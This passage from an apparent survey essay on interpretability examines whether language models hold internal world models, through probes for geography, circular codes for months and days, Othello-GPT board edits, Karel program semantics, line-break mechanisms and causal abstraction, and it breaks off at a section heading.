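Barenholtz's conclusion seems right, but two of his results suggest that the models encode more geography than their R² scores indicate. First, Pythia's typical error for place is less than half that of the article vectors, though their R² is about the same. R² squares each error, so a few places put on the wrong continent can outweigh many small improvements. Second, he removed everything in Llama-2's activations that a linear function of a place's country could predict. A new probe trained on what was left could not locate places on a world map, but its correlations within countries were 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude,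 up from 0.35 and 0.23 for the original probe. The original probe had probably mainly fit the differences between countries, which account for nearly all the variation, and missed much of the local geography. When he also removed whatever GloVe's vectors could predict beyond the country, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39.

When he also left out whole continents, every set of vectors, including Llama-2's, did worse than guessing the average location. When he left out periods of history, Llama-2 scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static embeddings he tested scored below zero. This is a small advantage for the language models on a task where knowing the century can't help much, because the probe wasn't trained on anyone from that period.

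Barenholtz extended the method to claims about inner states. Other researchers had found that language models' activations distinguish sentences about pain from closely matched sentences about fear, sadness and other things. Averaged word vectors also distinguished them, scoring 0.85 to 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the models scored 0.91 to 1.00. The averaged vectors also often identified which of 12 emotions a character in a story felt, although the writer had been told never to name the emotion. A story about grief still contains other words associated with grief.

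He doesn't claim that language models lack internal models of the world. Their advantage over static embeddings could come from a better record of word associations or from something different in kind, and the comparison doesn't show which. It also doesn't address experiments that edit a model's activations and change its behaviour. The article vectors have an unfair advantage because the right person or place is already identified for them and because they come from Wikipedia, the source of the test names. The largest model he tested was Llama-2-7B, and larger models may have finer maps.

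### How word counts produce circles and maps

Barenholtz shows that word associations contain geographic information but does not explain why they produce regular shapes. Language models often arrange the months in a circle and historical years along a curve. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive these shapes from the simple assumption that how often two such words occur together depends only on the distance between the things they name. Under this assumption, January and February should be as closely associated as June and July.

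Let P(i) be how often word i occurs and P(i, j) how often words i and j occur near each other. Their association is roughly

M(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ],

which is zero if the words meet as often as chance would predict and positive if they meet more often. Methods such as Word2Vec in effect look for vectors that reproduce this table. For each pair of words, multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products should give M(i, j), as nearly as the number of dimensions allows.

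Number the months from 0 to 11. On the assumption above, M(i, j) = C(i − j), where C depends only on the number of months between the two, counted the shorter way round the year. Every row of the table is then the previous row shifted by one place. The coordinates of the embedding come from the table's eigenvectors, which are patterns across the months that the table changes only in size. Waves that fit a whole number of cycles, k, into the year are patterns of this kind:

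Σⱼ C(i − j) cos(2πkj/12) = λₖ cos(2πki/12), where λₖ = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πkd/12).

To check this, write j as i − d and expand the cosine. The terms with sines cancel because C is the same for d months forwards and d months back. The calculation works equally well for a sine wave, with the same λₖ, so for k from 1 to 5 the waves come in pairs. Each pair gives month i the two coordinates

√(λₖ/6) × (cos(2πki/12), sin(2πki/12)).

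For k = 1, these are points on a circle, with each month 30 degrees further round than the last.

This circle is the most visible shape when months further apart are less closely associated. Suppose C is 1 for a month with itself and halves with each month of separation. Then λ₁ is about 1.98, λ₂ about 0.98 and λ₃ about 0.61. The wave with k = 0 gives every month the same coordinate, so it doesn't affect the distances between them. Plotting the two directions in which the vectors vary most shows the circle, and the faster waves add smaller ripples in other dimensions.

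Years have a first and a last, so their waves need not complete whole cycles, and they form an open curve with ripples. Distance between places has two dimensions, so places form a curved sheet. Karkada and colleagues found these patterns both in word embeddings they computed from Wikipedia and in a language model, Gemma 2 2B. The patterns for the 48 contiguous US states were close to those they calculated by assuming that association depends only on distance on the map. In the Wikipedia embeddings, the curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, because so much happened then that those years appear alongside unusual words.

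The theory also explains why linear probes work. A sum of waves of different lengths can approximate a straight line, so a probe can combine them into a scale of years or degrees, and each extra wave makes the scale more precise. But a sum that follows a line over one range may depart from it outside that range. A probe trained without the Americas could therefore fail there even if the network had a smooth map of the whole world. This makes Barenholtz's test with missing continents weaker evidence against a map than it seems.

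Some of the patterns in Gemma's states reflect how text is split into tokens. Its states for 1735, 1835 and 1935 were similar because the model reads each digit as a separate token. Another pattern distinguished names with two tokens, such as West Virginia and New York. Static embeddings misplace "May" among the months because it is also a verb, and they can't use context to correct this. In Gemma, the months formed a better circle in later layers when the prompt made clear that "May" was a month. Karkada and colleagues say that their theory, which they derived for word embeddings, doesn't yet explain this improvement.

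### When the text mirrors the world

Karkada and colleagues also removed the direct evidence by setting the association between every two months to zero, as if months appeared near each other only by chance, and then computed new embeddings. The months still formed a circle in the right order because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

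In their explanation, a hidden variable, the time of year, affects how often each of these words occurs. A defender of world models can reply that the text gets this structure from the world, since people write about skiing in December because there is snow. On this view, if a network's internal states match the text, and the text matches the world, then the states also match the world, so a network that tracks the statistics of the text also tracks the seasons.

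*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) makes a similar argument against the octopus thought experiment. Simple linear maps can align vectors learned from text with vectors learned from images, so text statistics alone may already contain some connection to what things look like. This evidence is weaker if researchers fit the map to pairs of words and pictures, because they then supply part of the connection themselves. The correction to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis also suggests that such representations agree mostly on which items are close neighbours.

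The reply works as long as the text and the world agree. When they disagree, a network can match only one of them, and which match counts as correct depends on how the network was trained. Barenholtz recommends testing places and dates that differ from what their names suggest, such as Milan, Tennessee. The average of the word vectors for "Milan" and "Tennessee" will lie somewhere between the two, but a model that computes the location should place the town in the United States. A researcher could also invent a town, describe it as an hour's drive south of Turin, and see where the probe places it. The town's name would have no co-occurrence statistics because no text has mentioned it, although "Turin" in the description would still provide a rough location. Moving the town an hour north or south in otherwise identical sentences would test whether the model represents its location more precisely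 than that.

### Changing what a program means

Researchers can control what the text contains when it describes an artificial world. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid. Their version has five operations: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. They trained a language model from scratch on 500,000 random programs. Each program came after five examples of what it does. An example showed an 8 × 8 grid before and after the program ran, but the text never showed the grid partway through. Given five new examples, the trained model wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time.

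Jin and Rinard then trained probes to read off the robot's state after each operation the model wrote: its position relative to its starting point, the direction it faced and whether an obstacle was in front of it. Word associations alone can't supply all of this, because the robot's position depends on the order of the operations. "Move, turn right" and "turn right, move" have the same average word vector, but if the robot starts facing north, the first leaves it one square north of where it began and the second leaves it one square east.

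But a probe could also succeed if the model only keeps a list of the operations so far and the probe learns to compute where they take the robot. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis. To test it, they changed the meanings of the operations without changing the model. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings. In another, every operation got a new meaning, so that "move" turned the robot left and "turn right" moved it forward. They ran the model's programs again under the new rules and trained new probes to read the new positions from the original activations. If the activations contain only a list of operations, a probe should learn any of these sets of rules equally well.

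The table gives the average accuracy across position, direction and obstacles, in per cent.

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did best with the original meanings, so the activations contain something that fits those meanings better than the alternatives. Performance dropped less with the swapped version, probably because, away from obstacles, the swap just mirrors the robot's path. A probe that can read the true path needs little extra computation to find its mirror image.

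But both gaps are smallest for the probe with two hidden layers, which reached 76.1% on rules that the model had never encountered. So the activations must contain a good deal of information about the operations themselves, as well as some about the robot. At one point early in training, when the model answered every request with the same nine operations, probes did equally well with the original and swapped meanings. For the simpler probes, the gap widened as the model got better at writing programs. A critic could also say that the new rules might be harder to learn because the robot turns and moves at different times, but a constant difference in difficulty would not explain why the gap widened.

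Jin and Rinard take their results as evidence against the octopus argument, at least for programs. Bender and Koller had allowed that a system could learn meaning from programs paired with tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to interpret the tests. Nobody equipped the Karel model this way; it only learned to predict the next token. But its training text showed the whole grid before and after each program. The octopus gets nothing like that from the islanders, and most text about cities doesn't come with a map.

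### Baselines for probes

Changing the meanings is one way to deal with the general problem that a probe can learn things the network doesn't contain. The usual remedy comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because these labels are random, a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between accuracy on the real parts of speech and accuracy on the random labels selectivity.

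A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes had almost the same accuracy on the real task, but the probe with the hidden layer could have memorised nearly everything. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second was more selective, 31.4 against 26.0. This may be because words are easier to identify in the first layer.

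Later researchers found problems with random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" gets the same label in every sentence, although it can be a noun or a verb, so the control doesn't resemble real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that got 74.48% on the control, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, although other tests pointed the opposite way. More recent work designs the control around a shortcut that the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. States from earlier in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising how early a state came. One of the controls therefore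 shuffled the labels only among states from the same position, and all 50 main probes still beat it.

Another common baseline is an untrained network with the same design but random weights. Such a network still passes on information about which words it received, which a probe may be able to use. If the probe does as well on the untrained network as on the trained one, training has contributed nothing that the probe can detect.

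*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, treats high selectivity, meaning that a probe predicts real labels much better than random ones, as a sign that a network encodes the property. For maps and timelines, high selectivity is not enough evidence. Gurnee and Tegmark tested their probes on names the probes had not seen, so the probes couldn't have succeeded by memorising labels. Static embeddings, like language models, also predict real locations far better than they could predict random ones. Comparisons with random labels or an untrained network can't distinguish a map from a set of word associations, which is why Barenholtz wants researchers to report results from static embeddings alongside every result of this kind.

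Jin and Rinard's method suggests a further control for maps. A researcher could move whole countries to random positions on the globe, keeping the layout of cities within each one, and train a new probe on the same activations. If the network only records which country each place is in, the probe should learn the scrambled map as easily as the real one. If the network arranges countries as they are on Earth, the real map should be easier to learn. The probe would have to be small, for instance limited to the few directions in which the activations vary most, because a probe with thousands of weights could probably learn either map.

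## Whether the network uses the structure found in it

Causal sensitivity requires that later layers respond to the relations on the map. A probe can't settle whether they do, even if it learns the real map more easily than a scrambled one. Researchers have tested for causal sensitivity by editing activations, but most edits change only one state, so a successful edit doesn't always show that the network uses relations.

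### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

The best-known experiments use the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares the players chose, not the state of the board.

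The model's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another version without any game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its top choice was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, while probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong property. The model predicts moves for both players, and it records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. A black disc is therefore "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. A linear probe for "black"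 would have to reverse its reading every turn, which it can't do. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were more than 99% accurate in the later layers.

To test whether the model used this board, Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the activations at the latest move until the probe reported a different colour for that square. They did this in each layer from the fourth onwards. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the model's top N predictions and counted every move wrongly included or left out. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by just adding the vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" in every layer.

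| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, on boards that no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's owner (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Each edit changes the state of a single square, but the right response to it depends on other squares. Suppose a row contains my disc, two of yours and an empty square, in that order. I can play on the empty square because I would trap both of your discs. If an edit turns the disc next to the empty square into mine, the move becomes illegal along this row because it no longer traps any of your discs. If the edit turns your other disc into mine instead, the move is still legal. The low error rates show that later layers combine the state of the edited square with the states of the other squares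 on its lines.

Li and colleagues also edited the squares one at a time to see which affected the model's top prediction. In the model trained on random games, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal. In a model trained on championship games, many other squares also affected the top prediction, as one would expect if the model had learned something about which moves are good.

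Other networks have such a board too. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) found that a linear probe can read the board even in a one-layer version of Othello-GPT. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they all learned the board layout and had very similar board features.

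### The arrangement of the squares

The edits show that the model uses the contents of squares in combination, but they don't test whether it uses distances in activation space. The probes provide 192 separate directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares, and these directions could work equally well if they were in no particular arrangement.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for an arrangement. Their probe gives each square a vector r and each state (mine, yours or empty) a vector f. It first turns the activations into a table of numbers, B, and then scores the claim that square s is in state c as

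score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c.

All 64 squares share the same three state vectors, and each square has the same vector whatever is on it. With 52 dimensions for squares and two for states, the probe reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters as the separate linear probes. Compressing the linear probes to the same size in the ordinary way gave only 85% accuracy, so the split into squares and states captures real regularities in the directions.

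The square vectors partly reflect the board's geometry. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours in the vector space are also its neighbours on the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares accounts for 54% of the variation in the similarity of their vectors. The figure was 24% for a control probe trained on the same boards but with random codes in place of the model's activations. Some of the geometry therefore comes from the way discs tend to be distributed in real games.

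Lee and colleagues also edited the pairing of a square with its state, and the model's predictions changed accordingly, with almost no errors even when they edited several squares at once. But edits with ordinary linear probes worked equally well, so this doesn't show that the model itself separates squares from states, and Lee and colleagues don't claim it does. They tried ten strengths of edit on each test position, which gives every method a better chance of success than a single fixed strength would. They didn't try moving a square's vector away from those of its neighbours, a change that would test whether the model needs the grid.

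### Many local rules

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, concluded that Othello-GPT probably has many local rules, rather than the single rule for trapping discs that an Othello program would normally apply everywhere on the board. For example, if someone has just played on A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the model shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule gives the wrong result if one of those discs was "mine", but later layers usually correct the mistake.

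Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. For 75.2% of them, they found a unit in layers 4 to 6 that almost perfectly detected a small group of patterns, including that one, that all make the same move legal. Switching off one such unit in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5% and hardly affected the probabilities of other moves. In the last layer, switching one off raised the move's probability by an average of 15%, so the units there normally lower it. Lin and colleagues suggest that this helps even out the probabilities, because every legal move was equally likely in the training games.

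In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search. For each unit, they fitted a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board that predicts how active the unit will be. For 913 of the 2,048 units in layer 5, a tree of at most four questions accounted for over 70% of the variation in the unit's activity.

Singh and colleagues' edit comes closer to testing relations than changing one disc does. For each square, they chose a pattern of three squares that makes a move there legal, and switched off the units whose trees responded to that pattern. As a control, they switched off the same units in positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. Outside the central 4 × 4 block, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases with the chosen pattern and 0.76% with the other,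 but the average fall was only twice as large, at 0.062 against 0.031. The units respond to particular relations among discs, but Singh and colleagues conclude that the model must have other ways to predict the same moves.

These findings give mixed support to structural theories. The model has an internal board, and its later layers respond to how discs are related. But it seems to detect these relations with separate detectors for separate places, much like the imagined network with a stored response for every city. Editing a single disc would succeed with or without such separate detectors, so its success doesn't show which way the model works.

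Commenters on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* questioned the contrast between an algorithm and a collection of rules. A compiled program that checks for legal moves also runs a long series of local checks, and someone without the source code might not recognise the rule behind them. Othello-GPT, a transformer with only eight layers, has to do many of these checks in parallel, because working out the board one move at a time could take up to 60 steps. If a short description could generate all its local rules, the model might in effect be running one algorithm in many places at once.

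Late in the game, Othello-GPT also seems to use shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the model often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its representation of the whole board is correct. By then few squares are empty, and most of them may be legal moves, so the model may be able to predict legal moves without computing who owns every disc. Yet edits to the board representation still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors. The model may combine this representation with simpler cues. If so, a successful edit can show that the predictions depend on the board representation, but not that they depend on it alone.

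In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves grows during a game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. The model's top choice can still be legal almost every time. They also measured how far the activations travel from one move to the next. This distance is a relation between successive states, so it is closer to Cummins's 1989 version of the theory than to a map. A score based on these distances ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. The distances therefore carry information about legality, but Cao and colleagues leave it to later work to edit the activations and test whether the model uses that information.

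### Several games in one network

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on two games at once. In one pair, the games had the same rules, but the second scrambled the names of the squares, so the same name meant a different square in each game. The probes' directions for the two games had a cosine of about 0.03, as unrelated vectors would. After a rotation chosen to line them up, the cosine was 0.98. Such a rotation can bring even random directions in a 512-dimensional space to 0.68, so most of that agreement, but not all of it, would have appeared even if the directions were unrelated.

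In the more convincing test, Chawla and colleagues estimated one rotation from pairs of activations in the two games. They then gave the network new sequences from the first game, rotated its activations partway through and let the later layers continue. Rotating the activations at any layer except the last made the predictions nearly perfect for the second game. Without the rotation, they were worse than random guesses. The rotation moved the whole arrangement of activations without changing any distance or angle within it, and the later layers could use it in its new position.

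The rotation left the distances unchanged but still changed which game the model predicted, so the later layers respond to the orientation of the arrangement as well as to distances.

In another pair of games, the rules differed on which trapped discs changed colour, so the same list of moves could produce two different boards. The network used nearly the same directions to represent both boards, and probes trained on one game could edit the board in the other almost as effectively as that game's own probes. A small group of components in layers 4 and 5 determined which rules the network followed. Chawla and colleagues examined positions where no move had yet revealed which game was being played, and looked at the moves that were legal in only one of the two games. Of the probability the network gave to these moves, a share of 0.48 went to those legal in standard Othello. Steering the components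 in one direction raised that share to 0.68, and steering them in the other lowered it to 0.01. The same edit to the next most relevant attention head in layer 5 had no effect, which makes it less likely that any sufficiently strong edit would have worked.

### From countries to capitals

Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick tested language models on relations between ordinary words, which lack the exact rules and known board of Othello. They gave a model the example that the capital of France is Paris, then asked for the capital of Poland. As Williams describes the experiment, certain layers added a vector to the activations that changed the model's answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw".

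The researchers added the vector from the Polish case in other prompts where the model was about to name a country. "China" became "Beijing" and "Somalia" became "Mogadishu". In 37% of cases the vector had no effect, and in many others it only moved the capital up the model's ranking of possible next words. The method failed less often for some other relations, such as that between a verb and its past tense.

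Suppose a layer has two units, with Poland at (1, 1) and Warsaw at (1, 4). The vector from Poland to Warsaw is (0, 3). If China is at (5, 2), adding the same vector gives (5, 5), which should be Beijing. If this worked for every country, the capitals would have the same arrangement as the countries, shifted by three units. The failures suggest that the match is at best approximate, or that the models also find capitals in other ways.

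This edit concerns a relation, because the same change works from many starting points. But the researchers supplied the vector themselves. Williams speculates that the model might compute it by comparing France with Paris in the prompt, then apply the result to Poland. He notes that nobody has established how a transformer would make this comparison. One could test this idea by shifting the activations for "Paris" by a known amount. If the model copies the difference, the activations that produce its answer about Poland should shift by the same amount.

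### Days on a circle

Some relations would be hard to capture with a single direction. Sunday comes right before Monday, but a straight line from Monday to Sunday would put them at opposite ends. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found circles for the days of the week and the months in several language models, and tested whether the models used them to answer questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?"

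"Not All Language Model Features Are Linear" tests whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle on which their activations represent the days of the week. The models were asked questions such as which day is two days after Monday, and the researchers moved the point for the starting day to another place on the circle. Moving Monday's point to Thursday's position should change the answer from Wednesday to Saturday. Such edits often changed the answer as predicted, which suggests that the models use the day's position on the circle to compute the answer.

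It is harder to tell whether the later layers also use the circle to do the sum. They might add two days by turning the point through two sevenths of a circle, in which case one operation would work for every day and the order of the points would be essential. Or they might identify the day from its point and look up the answer in a stored table, in which case any other arrangement of seven points would work as well. Moving Monday's point to Thursday's place would produce "Saturday" either way.

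### Comparing two lengths by rotation

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a case where the model's computation depends more on the shape itself. They studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to track how many characters are on the current line, infer the width from earlier lines and determine whether the next word will fit.

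Each character count corresponds to a point on a curve that winds through about six dimensions of activation space, with nearby counts close together. Line widths lie on a similar curve. The network uses attention to compare the count with the width. An attention head multiplies the current token's vector by one learned matrix and an earlier token's vector by another, then multiplies the results coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. The higher this sum, the more information the head takes from the earlier token.

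A circle gives a simplified version of the mechanism. Let the position for a count of c characters be (cos 3c°, sin 3c°), and the position for a width of w characters be (cos 3w°, sin 3w°). A head can turn the first circle forward by 3d degrees, so that each count lines up with the width that is d characters greater. The score is then

cos 3(c + d)° cos 3w° + sin 3(c + d)° sin 3w° = cos 3(w − c − d)°.

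The score is highest when d characters remain on the line. The same rotation works for every width because it makes the score depend only on the difference between w and c.

| Characters left | Score of a head with d = 5 | Score of a head with d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 0.00 | 0.71 |

The second head alone can't distinguish 5 characters left from 35, but the two heads together can. Gurnee and colleagues found that several heads in the model respond at different distances from the end of the line, and that their combined output gives a finer estimate than any of them alone.

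The model's curve also has more dimensions than a circle, which can make the scores sharper. Suppose we add a second pair of coordinates that turns three times as fast. At 15 characters from the head's target, the first pair contributes cos 45° ≈ 0.71 and the second cos 135° ≈ −0.71. The total falls from 2 at the target to 0, whereas with one circle it falls only from 1 to 0.71.

Finally, the model compares the space left with the length of the next word. It represents these two quantities along nearly perpendicular directions. If we plot one against the other, a straight line separates the words that fit from those that don't, so a linear calculation is enough to decide whether a word fits.

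When Gurnee and colleagues removed the dimensions that carry the character count, the model mainly got worse at predicting line breaks. Like the Othello edits, this intervention changes a single state. The evidence that the model uses a relation between states comes from the attention heads. The character counts and the line widths each lie on a curve, and the heads' weights rotate one curve relative to the other. If the counts were in a random order along their curve, no single rotation could match them all with the right widths. Facchin's objection that a network holds only one point of activation space at a time doesn't apply here, because the count is at the current token and the width is at an earlier one.

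Cowley and colleagues cite this mechanism as an example of attention heads aligning two distant arrangements before comparing them. In their own results on water words and temperatures, they do not identify any heads that compare the two.

### Arrangements learned from the prompt

Networks can also form an arrangement that contributes little to their performance. In *In-Context Learning of Representations* (2024), Core Francisco Park and colleagues assigned ordinary words, such as "apple" and "bird", to the points of a grid without regard to their meaning. They then gave a language model a long list of words produced by a random walk on the grid, so that each word was a neighbour of the one before. As the list grew longer, the model's activations for the words came to resemble the grid, and the model became better at continuing the walk with a neighbouring word.

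The model could have done this without the grid, by retrieving the words that had followed "apple" earlier in the prompt and outputting one of them. The same process could also produce the grid as a side effect. If attention adds information about each word's neighbours in the walk to that word's activations, words with the same neighbours will have more similar activations, and the activations as a whole will start to look like the grid.

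Michael Lepori and colleagues tested whether models can use such arrangements by giving them further tasks that depended on the new structure. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), they report that open-weight models often did badly even when their activations encoded the structure. The strongest reasoning models they tested did not reliably use new patterns from the prompt either. Under RSA, the rearranged activations would still have scored as a good match with the grid.

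### How an edit can mislead

An edit can change a network's output in a way that has nothing to do with how the network normally works. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described one way this can happen. Suppose a layer has three units, whose activations are always (1, 0, 1) for northern cities and (−1, 0, −1) for southern cities. The model answers "north" if the third activation plus twice the second is positive. Later layers don't use the first unit, and the second is always zero, so in practice only the third matters.

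Suppose a researcher finds the direction (1, 1, 0). It separates the cities perfectly, because the first two units add up to 1 for the north and −1 for the south. She patches a southern city's activations along this direction, adding (1, 1, 0) so that the sum matches a northern city's. The result is (0, 1, −1). Twice the second unit plus the third is now 2 − 1 = 1, so the answer changes to "north".

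She would be wrong to conclude that the model uses this direction, because its effect on the output comes entirely from a part that carries no information about cities. The edit opened a dormant pathway, a route to the output that the network's normal activations never use. She can detect this from the second unit, which is now 1, a value it never takes without the edit.

In 2025, Satchel Grant and colleagues showed that common kinds of edit often push activations outside their usual range. They argue that this can be harmless, as when later layers ignore the change, but that it can also activate a dormant pathway and give a false explanation. They propose adding a penalty to the search for an edit, to keep the edited activations close to ones the network produces naturally. This makes an edit less likely to activate a dormant pathway but doesn't rule it out.

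The Othello edits are open to some of this doubt. Chawla and colleagues note that adding a vector in all eight layers may change the activations too much. The edits did produce the legal moves for a specific new position, which a random disturbance would rarely do, and this is evidence that the network uses the board. Li and colleagues' success on unreachable boards also shows that the later layers can combine squares in ways the training games never required. But their experiment did not measure whether the edits moved activations outside their normal range, which is a separate question from whether a board is reachable.

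An edit can also have no effect even when the network uses the structure. When Li and colleagues changed the disc on C4 in layer 5, the next layer changed it back, because it could still use unedited activations from earlier moves. The change persisted only when they repeated the edit in later layers. A researcher who edited one layer and saw no effect might have wrongly concluded that the network didn't use its representation of the board.

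In the three-unit example, the researcher could have caught the mistake by comparing the edited activations with natural ones, or by editing each unit separately. Changing the first unit alone would have no effect. Copying only the third unit from a northern city would give (−1, 0, 1) and change the answer to "north" without using the second unit.

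## When a match between a network and a causal model is informative

An edit to one state tests one link in a network. Causal abstraction is a theory from interpretability research for testing whether a whole set of edits has the effects that a simple algorithm predicts. The survey *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) credits Atticus Geiger and colleagues with the first study to apply the idea to AI models. They later presented it as a general foundation for the field in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). We can read causal abstraction as another version of structural correspondence, in which the mirrored relation is cause and effect instead of distance.

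### Testing for a partial sum

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher suspects that it adds a and b first. She writes this hypothesis down as a high-level model, which is a small SCM without noise:

S = a + b, output = S + c.

The high-level model predicts both the output for a given input and how the output changes if we change a variable inside the model. Take 1, 2, 3 as the base input and 10, 20, 40 as the source input. On the base, S is 1 + 2 = 3 and the output is 3 + 3 = 6. If we replace S with its value on the source, 30, and keep c at 3, the output becomes 30 + 3 = 33.

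To run the same test on the network, the researcher needs an alignment map, which specifies which part of the activations corresponds to S. Suppose one layer has two units, with activations a + b and c, and the next layer adds them. She maps S to the first unit. In an interchange intervention, she then runs the network on the base input but replaces that unit's activation with its value from the run on the source. This is a kind of patching in which the expected result comes from the high-level model. Here the first unit becomes 30 and the network outputs 33, as predicted.

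A rival algorithm adds b and c first:

T = b + c, output = a + T.

Both algorithms give the right answer to every sum, so we can't tell them apart from the network's ordinary outputs. But for this base and source, the rival predicts 1 + 60 = 61. Copying the first unit gives 33, copying the second gives 43 and copying both gives 70, so neither unit plays the role of T. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs on which the network's output matches the high-level model's.

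In real networks, a variable seldom has its own unit. Geiger and colleagues therefore developed distributed alignment search, which learns the alignment map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The researcher decides how many dimensions each variable may occupy, generates many pairs of inputs, and uses the high-level model to compute the correct output for each pair after a variable's value is swapped between them. The search starts with an arbitrary rotation of activation space. For each pair, it rotates both sets of activations, swaps the chosen coordinates, reverses the rotation and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation to make the correct output more probable, while the network's weights stay fixed. Finally, the researcher measures accuracy on new pairs.

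A high score is evidence that the network implements an algorithm, but the algorithm need not mirror any causes in the world. In the hotel where the levers are only indicators, a network might put the chance of a lit lamp at 0.9 whenever a prompt mentions a raised lever, even if a guest has just pushed it up. The high-level model "lever position → answer" would get a perfect interchange score, because swapping in a different state for the lever changes the answer. The arrow correctly describes the network's computation, although the levers have no effect on the lamps.

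### Any network, any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction does not limit the alignment map to rotations. It requires only that the map be reversible, so that each point in activation space has its own set of new coordinates. Sutter and colleagues prove that with no further limit, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, given five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
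- Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each variable its own unit, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The two-unit layer above fails the second condition. Its activations are (3, 3) for both 1 + 2 + 3 and 2 + 1 + 3, so no map could recover the value of b + c from them. Larger networks seem to lose little information in this way. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost certainly has different activations for every input.

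The proof relies on activation space containing far more points than there are inputs. The map can assign new coordinates to each point that an input produces, chosen so that any single coordinate identifies the input. After an interchange, some coordinates identify the base and others the source. No input produces such a mixture, so the map can send it back to any unused point in activation space, and the proof picks one from which the network outputs whatever the algorithm predicts. In effect, the map is a lookup table containing the algorithm's answers, and the network only has to read them out. As in Newman's argument, when the mapping can be chosen freely, a match shows little more than that there are enough points, and in this case also that the network answers the task correctly.

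Sutter and colleagues call the result the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly, but one who allows any map can find whatever variables she looks for.

### Matches in networks that cannot do the task

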